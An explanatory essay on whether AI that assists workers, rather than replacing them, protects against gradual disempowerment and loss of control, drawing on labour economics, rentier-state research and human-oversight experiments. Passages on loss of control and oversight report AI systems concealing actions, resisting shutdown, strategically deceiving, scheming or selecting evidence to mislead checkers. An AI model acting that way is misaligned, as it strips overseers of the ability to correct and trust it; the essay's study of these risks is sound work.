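# Does AI that assists people, instead of replacing them, reduce gradual disempowerment and loss of control?

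## The argument that assisting people also keeps them in control

Economists distinguish augmentation, in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps a person do a job, from automation, in which AI does the job in the person's place. In the 2020s, several prominent economists argued that developers and governments should favour augmentation, mostly because they were worried about wages, inequality and political power. Some writers on AI safety, a field that studies how people might lose the ability to direct AI systems, have since made a similar recommendation. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine propose AI that augments people as the short-term part of a longer programme.

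People worried about gradual disempowerment and people worried about loss of control both hope that a person who still does part of the work will keep some control over the rest. An employer who needs that person has to bargain with them, and someone who handles an AI's output every day is well placed to notice when it goes wrong. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other.

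### Augmentation and automation in a single job

Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better, or do something new, while the person still contributes to the result. Automation means using AI to do a task in place of a person. A literary translator who checks an AI's draft of a novel against the original, repairs the jokes and rewrites the dialogue is using AI for augmentation. A firm that sells the same draft unread has automated the translation. The difference is whether a person's work goes into the book, and the software may be identical in both cases.

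Much of publishing falls between the two. Translators call the polishing of machine drafts "post-editing". According to The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature?* (2025), its supporters expect translators to move into that role and stay in the trade. But the role can become very small. 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels* reports on a joint statement by a French translators' association and an activist group, which says HarperCollins France has been telling its contract translators that machines will replace them in 2026. An outside company would run the novels through a machine translation system, and the text would then be checked. The translators would lose some or all of their income from this work.

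If a person does the checking, there is still a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in or approve a step. Whether that person adds anything depends on how many minutes they get per chapter, whether they read English well, and whether anyone will hold a book back if they object. The system they check may also be more or less independent. An assistant informs or drafts for a person who then acts, while an agent plans and acts on its own over many steps. A publishing agent, for example, might choose the titles, translate them, lay them out and upload them to a shop.

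A person can be present in such a process without being indispensable to it, and neither amounts to control. The checker of romances is present, but the publisher could perhaps drop the check and sell nearly as many books. The only available translator from a rare language may be indispensable and still have no say in what the publisher does with the text. An editor who has the authority to stop a book, the skill to see why it should be stopped and the time to read it does control that step, even if the firm could easily hire someone else.

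### One worker's help, another's replacement

The definitions work for one person and one task, but the same tool can both automate and augment work across a whole labour market. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) write in *The Turing Transformation* that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation", and give translation as an example. AI that conveys a plain message well enough probably hurts the tens of thousands of translators in the United States, but it helps small traders who could never write to foreign buyers before. The paper cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu in which machine translation raised exports by eBay sellers by 17.5%.

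In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and output is the smaller of the amounts done of each, Y = min(y₁, y₂), so neither task is worth anything without the other. Anyone can do task 2, but only skilled workers do task 1 well. Each worker has two hours and could earn w per hour elsewhere. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who spend an hour on each task and each produce 1 unit. Once an AI can do task 1 at a cost of c per unit, any worker can spend both hours on task 2, though splitting the job wastes a share β of the output. After the firm has paid for the AI, each worker yields 2(1 − β)(1 − c).

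Some illustrative numbers help. Let w = 0.3, β = 0.3 and c = 0.4. Before the AI, an unskilled worker earned 0.6 elsewhere, while a skilled worker, if scarce, could bargain for as much as 1. Afterwards each worker yields 0.84. If workers collect all of it, as the model assumes, every unskilled worker gains 0.24 and a skilled one loses up to 0.16. With two unskilled workers for each skilled one, workers as a group come out ahead. If everyone was skilled and well paid to begin with, the same AI simply lowers pay. (The brief leaves open whether the owners of the AI would have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves, in which case the happy version disappears.)

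In the model, the AI can also reduce workers' leverage, the influence people have because others would lose something if they withheld their work, spending or consent. Being able to adopt the AI gives a firm a stronger bargaining position in wage talks, even if adopting it would not be profitable. The skilled worker's wage premium can therefore shrink without any visible change to the job.

Technology that augments people can also increase wage inequality. Personal computers and the internet did things no person could do, which makes them closer to augmentation than to automation, but *The Turing Transformation* argues that they raised the earnings of educated workers and reduced the share of workers earning middle wages.

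Economists who want to steer AI towards helping workers partly accept this point. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technologies into five kinds: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, those that make machines better at theirs, those that automate, those that let less expert people do expert work, and those that create new human tasks. They conclude that only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers. Of the three aircraft maintenance tools they imagine, one uses a headset with cameras and sensors to tell an untrained person which screw to turn. Another advises a trained mechanic on which tests to run and handles the paperwork. With both tools a person still does the work, but the first makes the mechanic's expertise unnecessary. Its untrained user also could not tell a wrong instruction from a right one, which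 should worry anyone relying on that person as a safeguard.

Gans, in *WTF is Pro-Worker AI?*, replied that schools also spread expertise to more people, and nobody calls universal education bad for workers. A teaching aid, one of the trio's own examples, might make teachers more valuable or might let many more people teach, and Gans doubts that anyone can know which in advance. Gans seems right about forecasting, but the distinction still has meaning, because one can look at a particular arrangement and ask whether the person's contribution changes the result. Augmentation is much more useful as a description of how people are using a tool than as a product label or a prediction.

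### Bargaining power

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes an economic case that the later debate keeps returning to. It argues that when AI lets people do things they never could before, they stay indispensable to the creation of value and keep their bargaining power in labour markets and in politics. They lose that power if AI instead replicates what they already do and becomes a substitute for them. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, which Brynjolfsson blames for turning researchers towards imitation. The trap is a stable state in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

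The argument depends on who holds knowledge. Most economically useful knowledge has been in people's heads, and each person can hold only a small part of it and cannot legally transfer it the way they could sell a machine. According to a theory of incomplete contracts (contracts that cannot spell out every eventuality), whoever controls an asset that a business cannot do without gets more income and a voice in decisions. Once knowledge becomes software, a single owner can buy, copy and concentrate it. This is also why Brynjolfsson doesn't think redistribution is enough. Those in charge of a fully automated economy could share its output generously, but if they changed their minds, the recipients would be in no position to resist.

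Brynjolfsson points out that the market price of an hour of human labour has risen more than tenfold since 1820, and that jet engines led to more pilots, even though each pilot could fly many more passenger-miles, because flying became so popular. He cautions that this history doesn't guarantee the same result with AI. Augmentation protects workers' bargaining power only if they remain hard to replace, which depends partly on demand. Suppose AI lets one translator do the work of five. If readers want five times as many translated books, all five keep their jobs and their bargaining power. If demand stays the same, only one keeps the job, and the other four have the skills to take over.

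Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects that the nineteenth-century knitting frame could be said to augment its operator only by overlooking the craftsmen whose livelihoods it took. Brynjolfsson's own example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop when it could have put robots at the tills. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. This is a fair objection, because the example shows that augmentation can create a great deal of value, but the claim about power needs further support. Brynjolfsson concedes in an endnote that the line between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice".

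If workers have leverage because their knowledge stays in their heads, an assistant can also weaken that leverage by recording what they know. An assistant that records every correction a translator makes helps the translator today, but those corrections may be training a substitute. Acemoglu and colleagues evidently see this problem, since their policy proposals include discouraging "expertise theft."

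### Institutions that need people

Brynjolfsson is concerned with workers' position relative to their employers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), extends this concern to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. The paper starts by observing that these systems serve human preferences tolerably well, which it calls being "aligned", but that nothing guarantees this.

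Two things keep the economy, the state and culture aligned with people's interests. The first is explicit action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is implicit, because these systems need human labour and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which wages largely fund, makes up around 70%, so firms that want to sell must make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Ideas also need people to hold them, and a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

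If AI removes the need for people, the implicit support disappears. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the explicit support then weakens too, because strikers have no needed labor to withhold and consumers without wages have little to spend. The damage also spreads between systems. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for friendlier rules. A government that taxes AI profits to support its citizens may fix the income problem, but it leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. In the severe one, they struggle to secure basic necessities. This can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

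This argument rests on a proposed mechanism. The closest test case is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil revenue and is less answerable to citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, but even there people still staff the ministries and the police. The paper acknowledges that the implicit support is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it.

Augmentation might prevent disempowerment by keeping institutions dependent on people. But Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell beneficial augmentation of human abilities from harmful displacement of human influence as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the question more than a year later and still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that keep strict human oversight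 to lose ground to firms that don't.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason the question is hard. A person working with an AI that distorts their picture of reality, or nudges them into value judgements that aren't really theirs, may still outcompete people working alone. If so, important work would drift away from human values even though a human took part in all of it.

### Two ways to lose control

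Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it distinguishes an active form from a passive one. In the active form, AI systems undermine oversight, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. This is more likely if they are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers, users or society intend. In the passive form, people gradually lose control as they come to rely broadly on AI for decisions and other important functions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both forms as loss of control and names gradual disempowerment as a possible route to it.

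In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of properties that would make active loss of control possible, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the case "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed. Uuk and colleagues also describe passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate decisions that then become too complex or opaque to review, but do not assess it.

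Writers often treat the active form as sudden and the passive form as slow. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes risks by speed, separating an abrupt, decisive catastrophe from smaller harms that accumulate until they cross a threshold. The two distinctions usually go together, but a misaligned system might gather influence over years, and a slow handover might end in a quick collapse.

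Passive loss of control is hard to spot because nobody has to seize anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Parliaments could keep meeting and boards could keep approving accounts even as they lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people keeping formal authority while losing effective influence, and treats this disempowerment as permanent only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain that influence.

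A person working alongside AI would have to do quite different things to guard against loss of control and gradual disempowerment. To guard against a misaligned system, somebody must be able to see that its output is wrong and have the power to stop it. The translator's wage bargain doesn't matter for this. Checking individual outputs does little against a gradual handover, since every output may be just what the institution ordered. Protection there depends on whether the institution would lose anything if people withdrew. The case for augmentation therefore has to show that it protects people against both risks, and that it can last once an AI working alone does as well as the person and the AI together.

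## How being needed at work gives people leverage

A hospital that cannot run its wards without nurses has to pay them. Nurses spend their wages, so shops and builders make things that nurses want. The state taxes both the wages and the spending, which gives it a financial reason to keep nurses trained, healthy and at work. Nurses who think their employer or government is cheating them can stop working, and someone with power will notice within hours.

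Kulveit and colleagues argue that, historically, states built public schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance on ordinary people for labour, taxes and military service made states more responsive to them. On this account, autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schools and the rule of law to get a productive population, which helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

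People have leverage because they can withhold their labour, purchases, taxes or obedience. Governments rely on most taxpayers to pay without constant coercion. Police and soldiers come from the population they control, so they may refuse to defend a government that harms that population badly enough. These forms of leverage need not disappear together. A government might still depend on human soldiers after AI profits provide plenty of tax revenue, or on human taxpayers after it automates its army.

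Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what they supply and nobody else can easily supply it instead. The sugar planters of British Guiana depended completely on workers who had almost no leverage, because the law punished anyone who stopped working and officials could ship in replacements. *Ballots over Barrels*, a study of modern Guyana (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), recounts that European colonists brought enslaved Africans there by force, and that after abolition in 1834 British officials encouraged Indians to come as indentured servants to keep the plantations going.

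### The gap between working together and AI alone

A worker's leverage depends on what the employer would lose if the worker left. Suppose a worker and an AI system together produce work worth 200 a day, while the AI alone produces work worth 120. The employer owns the AI, and the worker has no other income. The worker therefore adds 80 a day. If the worker and employer split this surplus equally, the worker earns 40 and the employer keeps 160.

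If the AI then improves so that the pair produce 220 and the AI alone produces 180, output rises by a tenth, but the surplus shrinks to 40 and the wage to 20. If a better tool instead let the pair produce 300 while the AI alone still produced 120, the surplus would be 180 and the wage 90.

| | Person and AI | AI alone | Gap | Wage | Employer keeps | Wage as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
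| Starting point | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| AI gets much better alone | 220 | 180 | 40 | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| The pair get much better together | 300 | 120 | 180 | 90 | 210 | 30% |

A worker's leverage depends on the gap between what the worker and the AI produce together and what the AI produces alone. An official counting augmented workers would count one in every row of the table, but the person whose AI can make 180 alone has very little to bargain with. The wage also equals what the employer loses on each day of a strike. That loss is a quarter of the employer's daily income at the starting point, a tenth once the AI alone makes 180, and more than two-fifths when the pair make 300.

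Writing J for joint output and A for what the AI makes alone, the wage is (J − A)/2 and the employer keeps (J + A)/2. So the employer gains as much from an extra 10 in A as from an extra 10 in J. Imagine an upgrade that lifts the AI's solo output from 120 to 180 and leaves the pair at 200. Customers get nothing more than before, but the wage drops from 40 to 10. The employer would pay up to 30 a day for a capability it never uses. (The unused option to adopt AI does much the same in the model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.)

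Brynjolfsson thinks another reason markets reward automation too much is that some of the harm from lost work falls on families and towns that had no part in the decision. The wage example adds to that worry because the employer has a private incentive to raise the AI's solo output even when a person stays in the job.

Income from elsewhere can raise the worker's wage, but only up to a point. If the worker could get u a day by leaving, from savings, another job or a state payment, the wage becomes (J − A + u)/2. With u at 20, the worker at the starting point would earn 50. But when the AI alone makes 180 and the pair make 220, cooperating adds only 40. A worker who could get 50 by leaving will leave, and the AI will do the work alone.

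### Replaceable workers and rented AI

The example has only one worker, but most employers can choose among several. Suppose a second person with the same skills is out of work. The employer can now hire either person to work with the AI, and if neither has any other income, they will underbid each other until the wage is close to nothing. A human still adds 80 to what the AI produces alone, but the employer doesn't need either person in particular. If the two agree not to undercut each other, the employer's only alternative is again the AI alone, and the job pays 40, which they can share. Unions exist largely to enforce such agreements.

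Workers' leverage depends on the number of jobs as much as on the pay in each. A firm with 1,000 jobs like the one at the starting point, each paying 40, would lose 40,000 a day if all its workers went on strike. Suppose AI then catches up completely in 900 of the jobs, while in the other 100 a new tool lifts joint output to 300. The remaining workers earn 90, more than twice their old pay, and the firm could truthfully describe them as augmented. But a strike by all of them would cost the firm only 9,000 a day, so the workforce has lost more than three-quarters of its power over the firm. The 900 workers who lost their jobs may well also be learning to do the remaining ones.

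Fewer people may be able to do those jobs in the long run, which would help those who can. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to take it over. That would make people's work less valuable even before AI matches their skill.

The worker's leverage also depends on who owns the AI. Suppose the worker rents it for 30 a day and sells directly to customers, keeping 170. (This works only if the customers don't rent the AI themselves.) The worker then bargains with whoever rents out the AI instead of with an employer. If the worker could make 60 without it, and only one company offers a good enough system, that company could raise the rent to almost 140 before the worker stopped using it. With a dozen rival systems, the rent would fall towards the cost of running one. The theory of incomplete contracts, which Brynjolfsson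 applies to workers' knowledge, leads to the same conclusion. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI companies to end up with this kind of bargaining power and collect rent from the whole economy.

### Labour's share and union contracts

For a whole economy, the nearest equivalent to the last column of the table is labour's share, the part of national income paid for work. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the American figure has held steady at about 60% for more than a century. Brynjolfsson, writing in 2022, saw growing evidence that labour's share was declining, and noted that the average real wage of Americans with only a high-school education had fallen over forty years. He thought changes in how firms used technology were the biggest cause, with trade among the others. Both descriptions may be right, because a drop of a few points over some decades hardly shows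 on a chart that covers a century. Neither is much evidence about the effects of today's AI systems, which firms had barely begun to use when these trends started.

Labour's share of income is a rather late and blunt measure of leverage. It can hold up while a small group of very well-paid people collects more of it. A simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, which builds on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, illustrates another problem. As AI takes over more tasks, wages rise at first, plausibly because cheap AI makes the few remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before the last task is automated. Someone watching wages would have been encouraged until shortly before the fall. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also propose other measures, such as AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

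Some workers have tried to bargain over the AI itself. American screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023, and the contract that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. In the wage example, clauses like these limit what the employer can make with AI alone, however capable the software is, but only while the contract lasts and only at the companies that signed it. The writers also won these terms when studios could not make their shows without them. A union that waits until AI alone makes 180 will have much less leverage.

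Jedlička (2026) suggests in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people threatened by AI may organise better than workers did in earlier waves of automation, because many are highly skilled professionals. That seems plausible for screenwriters, who already had a strong union. It is less obvious for programmers or analysts, whose employers can move work abroad more easily than mine owners could.

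### Governments that can live without taxpayers

Political scientists have mostly used oil exporters to test whether rentier states, whose governments don't need their citizens' taxes, answer to those citizens less. Drago and Laine take such countries as the model for states that would live on taxes from AI companies. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Oil and gas bring in about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

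Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to estimate how a country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 related to its fuel exports, as a share of its economy, five years earlier. The estimates controlled for income, the size of the Muslim population, OECD membership and the country's own past score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops did not lower democracy scores. This is what one would expect if leverage comes from being needed, because farming employs many more people for each dollar of exports and puts less money directly into the treasury.

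States that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, but allowing for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Oil money also lets rulers buy support and pay for security forces. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but these had not turned into pressure for democracy.

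A more serious problem is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross in effect compared each country only with itself over time, as a footnote in the paper reports. This matters because a country may rely on oil for the same reason that it is undemocratic. For example, a weak or predatory government may have prevented other industries from growing. To deal with this kind of bias, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, assembled data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy, and thought it might have done so in at most eight of 53 countries that relied on resources.

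Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980 oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked at whether oil states became more democratic without checking how much further other countries had moved.

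*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tests the link in the other direction, using 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades, so the comparison with other oil producers is more informative. After fifteen years, the countries with declining production had gained about nine points relative to other producers on a hundred-point scale of democracy. Their government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections became more competitive. The researchers are cautious about saying that the decline in oil caused these changes, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

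Oil did little to make rulers less dependent on their citizens until the government received money from it. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, attributed much of the earlier disagreement to poor data on government revenue. With better data, they found a large effect and traced it to changes in government revenue rather than to resource income itself. By analogy, a booming AI industry would make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government could tax or own it. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments might lose income tax as jobs disappeared and collect very little in its place.

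Existing institutions also matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence of a curse when they did not control for the democratic institutions a country already had. Ross found no discernible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. In Guyana, where ExxonMobil found huge offshore deposits in 2015, a government stayed in office for five months after losing the 2020 election. Swenson and Schmoll blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country, where parties had fought over election results long before oil was found. Their evidence includes only eleven interviews, and a few years of oil money cannot show what thirty years would do, but the case is a reason not to blame oil for everything that goes wrong in an oil state.

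In a separate conference abstract, *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson say that scholars still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists. They see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule, and Ross (2015) reached the same judgement in a review of the field. The best-supported claim is therefore that money from outside helps rulers who are already unaccountable to remain so. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

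Norway is the usual counterexample to the idea that a state must need its people's taxes in order to treat them well. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per inhabitant, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine accept this but point out that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and that few countries start with both. Norway does refute the idea, but it is weaker evidence about a state that needs nothing from its people, because about 70% of Norway's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run the ministries, the courts and the oil platforms.

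People can also be provided for without having influence. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Omanis got hospitals and schools without being able to choose their ruler. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences between countries by the threats that ruling elites believe they face.

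Rentier states sell their oil to foreigners, while AI companies may need customers at home, so consumers would keep some leverage as long as they had money. But AI could replace police and tax inspectors, which oil can't. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and because AI doesn't run out.

### Soldiers, culture and advice

A country could keep every worker productive, well paid and hard to replace, and still lose the protection that comes from soldiers and police who can refuse orders. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check, both by replacing people who might refuse and by letting governments predict and stop unrest before it spreads. The planters of British Guiana could ignore how much they needed their workers because the colony's law and its enforcers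 backed them. A government that could use machines to force people to work at little cost would have less reason to bargain with them. Automated policing could therefore cancel the leverage that augmentation had preserved in hospitals and factories.

Culture depends even less on paid work, since people shape it mostly without pay, as readers, parents, believers and friends. Keeping writers employed would not necessarily keep culture under human control, because an AI that helps someone write also suggests phrases and influences their taste.

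Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading. But Sydney spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily, and people could not have stopped that by going on strike.

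Officials who rely on AI advice can be indispensable without being in control, and the gap between the two is wider than in any job in a firm. The law may require a minister's signature before a rule takes effect, so in the terms of the wage example the AI alone produces nothing. But if an AI system proposed the rule, drafted it, summarised the objections and explained what existing law allows, the minister may still have decided very little. Similarly, an election cannot take place without voters, but this doesn't protect them against whoever shapes the advice they rely on when they choose.

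Workplace leverage has never covered everyone. Children, pensioners and people too ill to work have little to withhold from an employer, yet many societies look after them through families, laws and votes. This may be evidence that people can keep their standing without being economically necessary. Someone who accepts the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* would answer that those protections developed in states that needed nearly everyone else.

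### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection to such arguments is that they leave out resistance. In gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. But people interpret what is happening to them, find someone to blame and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison companies' training data.

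Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Communist Party of China can steer both the technology and public debate about it, so a single worldwide loss of human power seems unlikely. The expectation of very powerful AI might also set off what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", an upheaval big enough to redirect or stop the development of such AI before it arrives.

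The possibility that people will resist is a good objection to any forecast that treats disempowerment as the natural end of present trends. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people lose leverage as institutions stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that each becomes less effective as AI takes over the work and the policing. Jedlička notes that their argument relies on automated security forces to prevent a revolt. Much therefore depends on whether people organise before governments can do without human soldiers and police.

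The historical examples are not very encouraging. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a failed uprising can entrench its targets for decades. Unrest might even speed up disempowerment if frightened governments responded by buying automated surveillance. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before any unrest. Differences between countries would delay disempowerment somewhat, though countries that held back might come under pressure from rivals that didn't.

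The study of declining oil producers gives some reason to think that resistance and leverage work together. After production peaked, protests grew but state violence did not, and elections became more competitive. Andersen and colleagues infer that the regimes were unable or unwilling to crack down. Rulers short of money seem to have found it harder to ignore protesters. If the same holds for AI, protests and strikes have their best chance while nurses, soldiers and taxpayers are still hard to replace. During that time, people could also win rules that would last after they are no longer needed at work, as the screenwriters tried to do with their contract.

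## Whether a person working with AI can keep it under control

A nurse whom a hospital cannot replace has leverage over the hospital, but may still be unable to tell when the ward's software recommends a wrong dose. Noticing the error depends on training, time and what the screen shows. AI that assists people can help prevent a loss of control only if those people notice such mistakes and can act on them.

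A person in the loop may do four different things. They may understand the system, which means knowing what it did, what information it used and where it tends to go wrong. They may judge whether a particular output is right. They may veto that output before it takes effect. And they may stop the system itself, including whatever it is doing for other people.

Someone can easily have one of these abilities without the others. The nurse can refuse to give a dose without knowing whether it is wrong. A pharmacist may correctly judge that it is wrong but have no way to block it. The hospital's IT manager could stop the software on every ward but never looks at a patient's chart. The supplier's engineers may understand how the software calculates doses but not know that the hospital has been entering patients' weights in pounds. Even with all four people available, the hospital could give wrong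 doses for months because nobody combined what they knew.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a list by Sterz and colleagues of what an effective overseer needs. The overseer must know enough to recognise a risk and have the means to intervene, such as a veto or a stop. They must also be in a fit state to do the job (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do it properly. Fitness and motivation affect every part of the job, and a long day of approving things can wear down both.

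### Working with a system and overseeing it

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company used to write 60 letters in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. With an AI drafting them, the handler sends 200 a day and has less than two and a half minutes for each. The handler still reads, corrects and signs every letter, so this is augmentation. But the company bought the software to get more letters out, and the handler may have lost or never gained each of the four abilities.

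The handler sees the finished letter but not the documents the system skipped, and so understands little about how the system reached its answer. In two and a half minutes, the handler can catch a wrong name but can't reread the customer's policy. The handler can veto a letter by rewriting it, but each rewrite takes the time meant for three other letters. Only head office or the supplier can stop the system. Even with unlimited time, a handler would miss some faults. If the system turned down valid claims from one region slightly more often than from others, each refusal might look reasonable, and only someone comparing thousands of letters would notice.

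Faas and colleagues ran four small workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked how an AI had graded students' tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their expertise, such as learning where the AI tended to award points unjustly, or concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and more insight into how the AI reached its decisions. The workshops did not measure how many errors the participants caught, so they are not evidence of how well people do this work.

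### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues described automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cues instead of searching and thinking for oneself. People with this bias miss problems that the machine fails to flag, and follow its recommendations even when other instruments contradict them. In a simulated flying task that Skitka's group reported in 1999, participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants who had no aid.

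People can also hurt the joint result by trusting a machine too little and ignoring good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reviews later attempts to get the balance right. Showing people the AI's confidence as a number, or an explanation of its answer, does not reliably help and can make them rely on it more. Asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. People also seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, which is often small because the AI is usually right. Telling the claims handler to be more careful would therefore probably achieve little while the quota stayed at 200.

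### Experiments on joint judgement

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, nevertheless think that people can improve the oversight of AI. They propose that researchers aim for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. People and AI systems make different mistakes, they argue, so a combination could catch errors that either would miss. They expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better checker overall, for three reasons. An AI checker might have particular weaknesses that another AI could exploit. People's values change, and the only way to settle what they want in a new situation is to ask them. An AI checker might also be scheming, whereas societies have long experience of guarding against dishonest people.

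Researchers built an AI that used a search engine to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly. Online workers, who had not been selected for skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time when a majority decided. The researchers then let the AI decide wherever it was confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%, so accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. The gain was only about 1.6 points because people decided about one sentence in seven.

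The researchers also gave workers nine kinds of help from the AI. Compared with unaided workers, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better on sentences the AI had got right and worse on sentences it had got wrong. Search results alone, or two opposing arguments from the AI, made no clear difference. Only showing workers the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy where the AI was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) without reducing it where the AI was wrong. Combining these workers' majority votes with the AI's confident answers brought accuracy to 91.3%.

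This was a success for complementarity, but with more practice the workers did just as well without the evidence. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence then made them less accurate than working unaided. The study also concerned ordinary factual mistakes, for which the researchers had reliable answers. An AI trying to mislead its checkers might choose its evidence to do so.

Jain then worked with two larger groups on harder material, with less encouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) took 1,886 questions from nine collections, covering knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception, and compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants. On the 952 questions kept for the final test, the AI scored 68.9%, the participants' majority vote scored 49.9%, and the best way of combining them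 scored 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone was about four questions, and the study was far too small to tell whether it was real.

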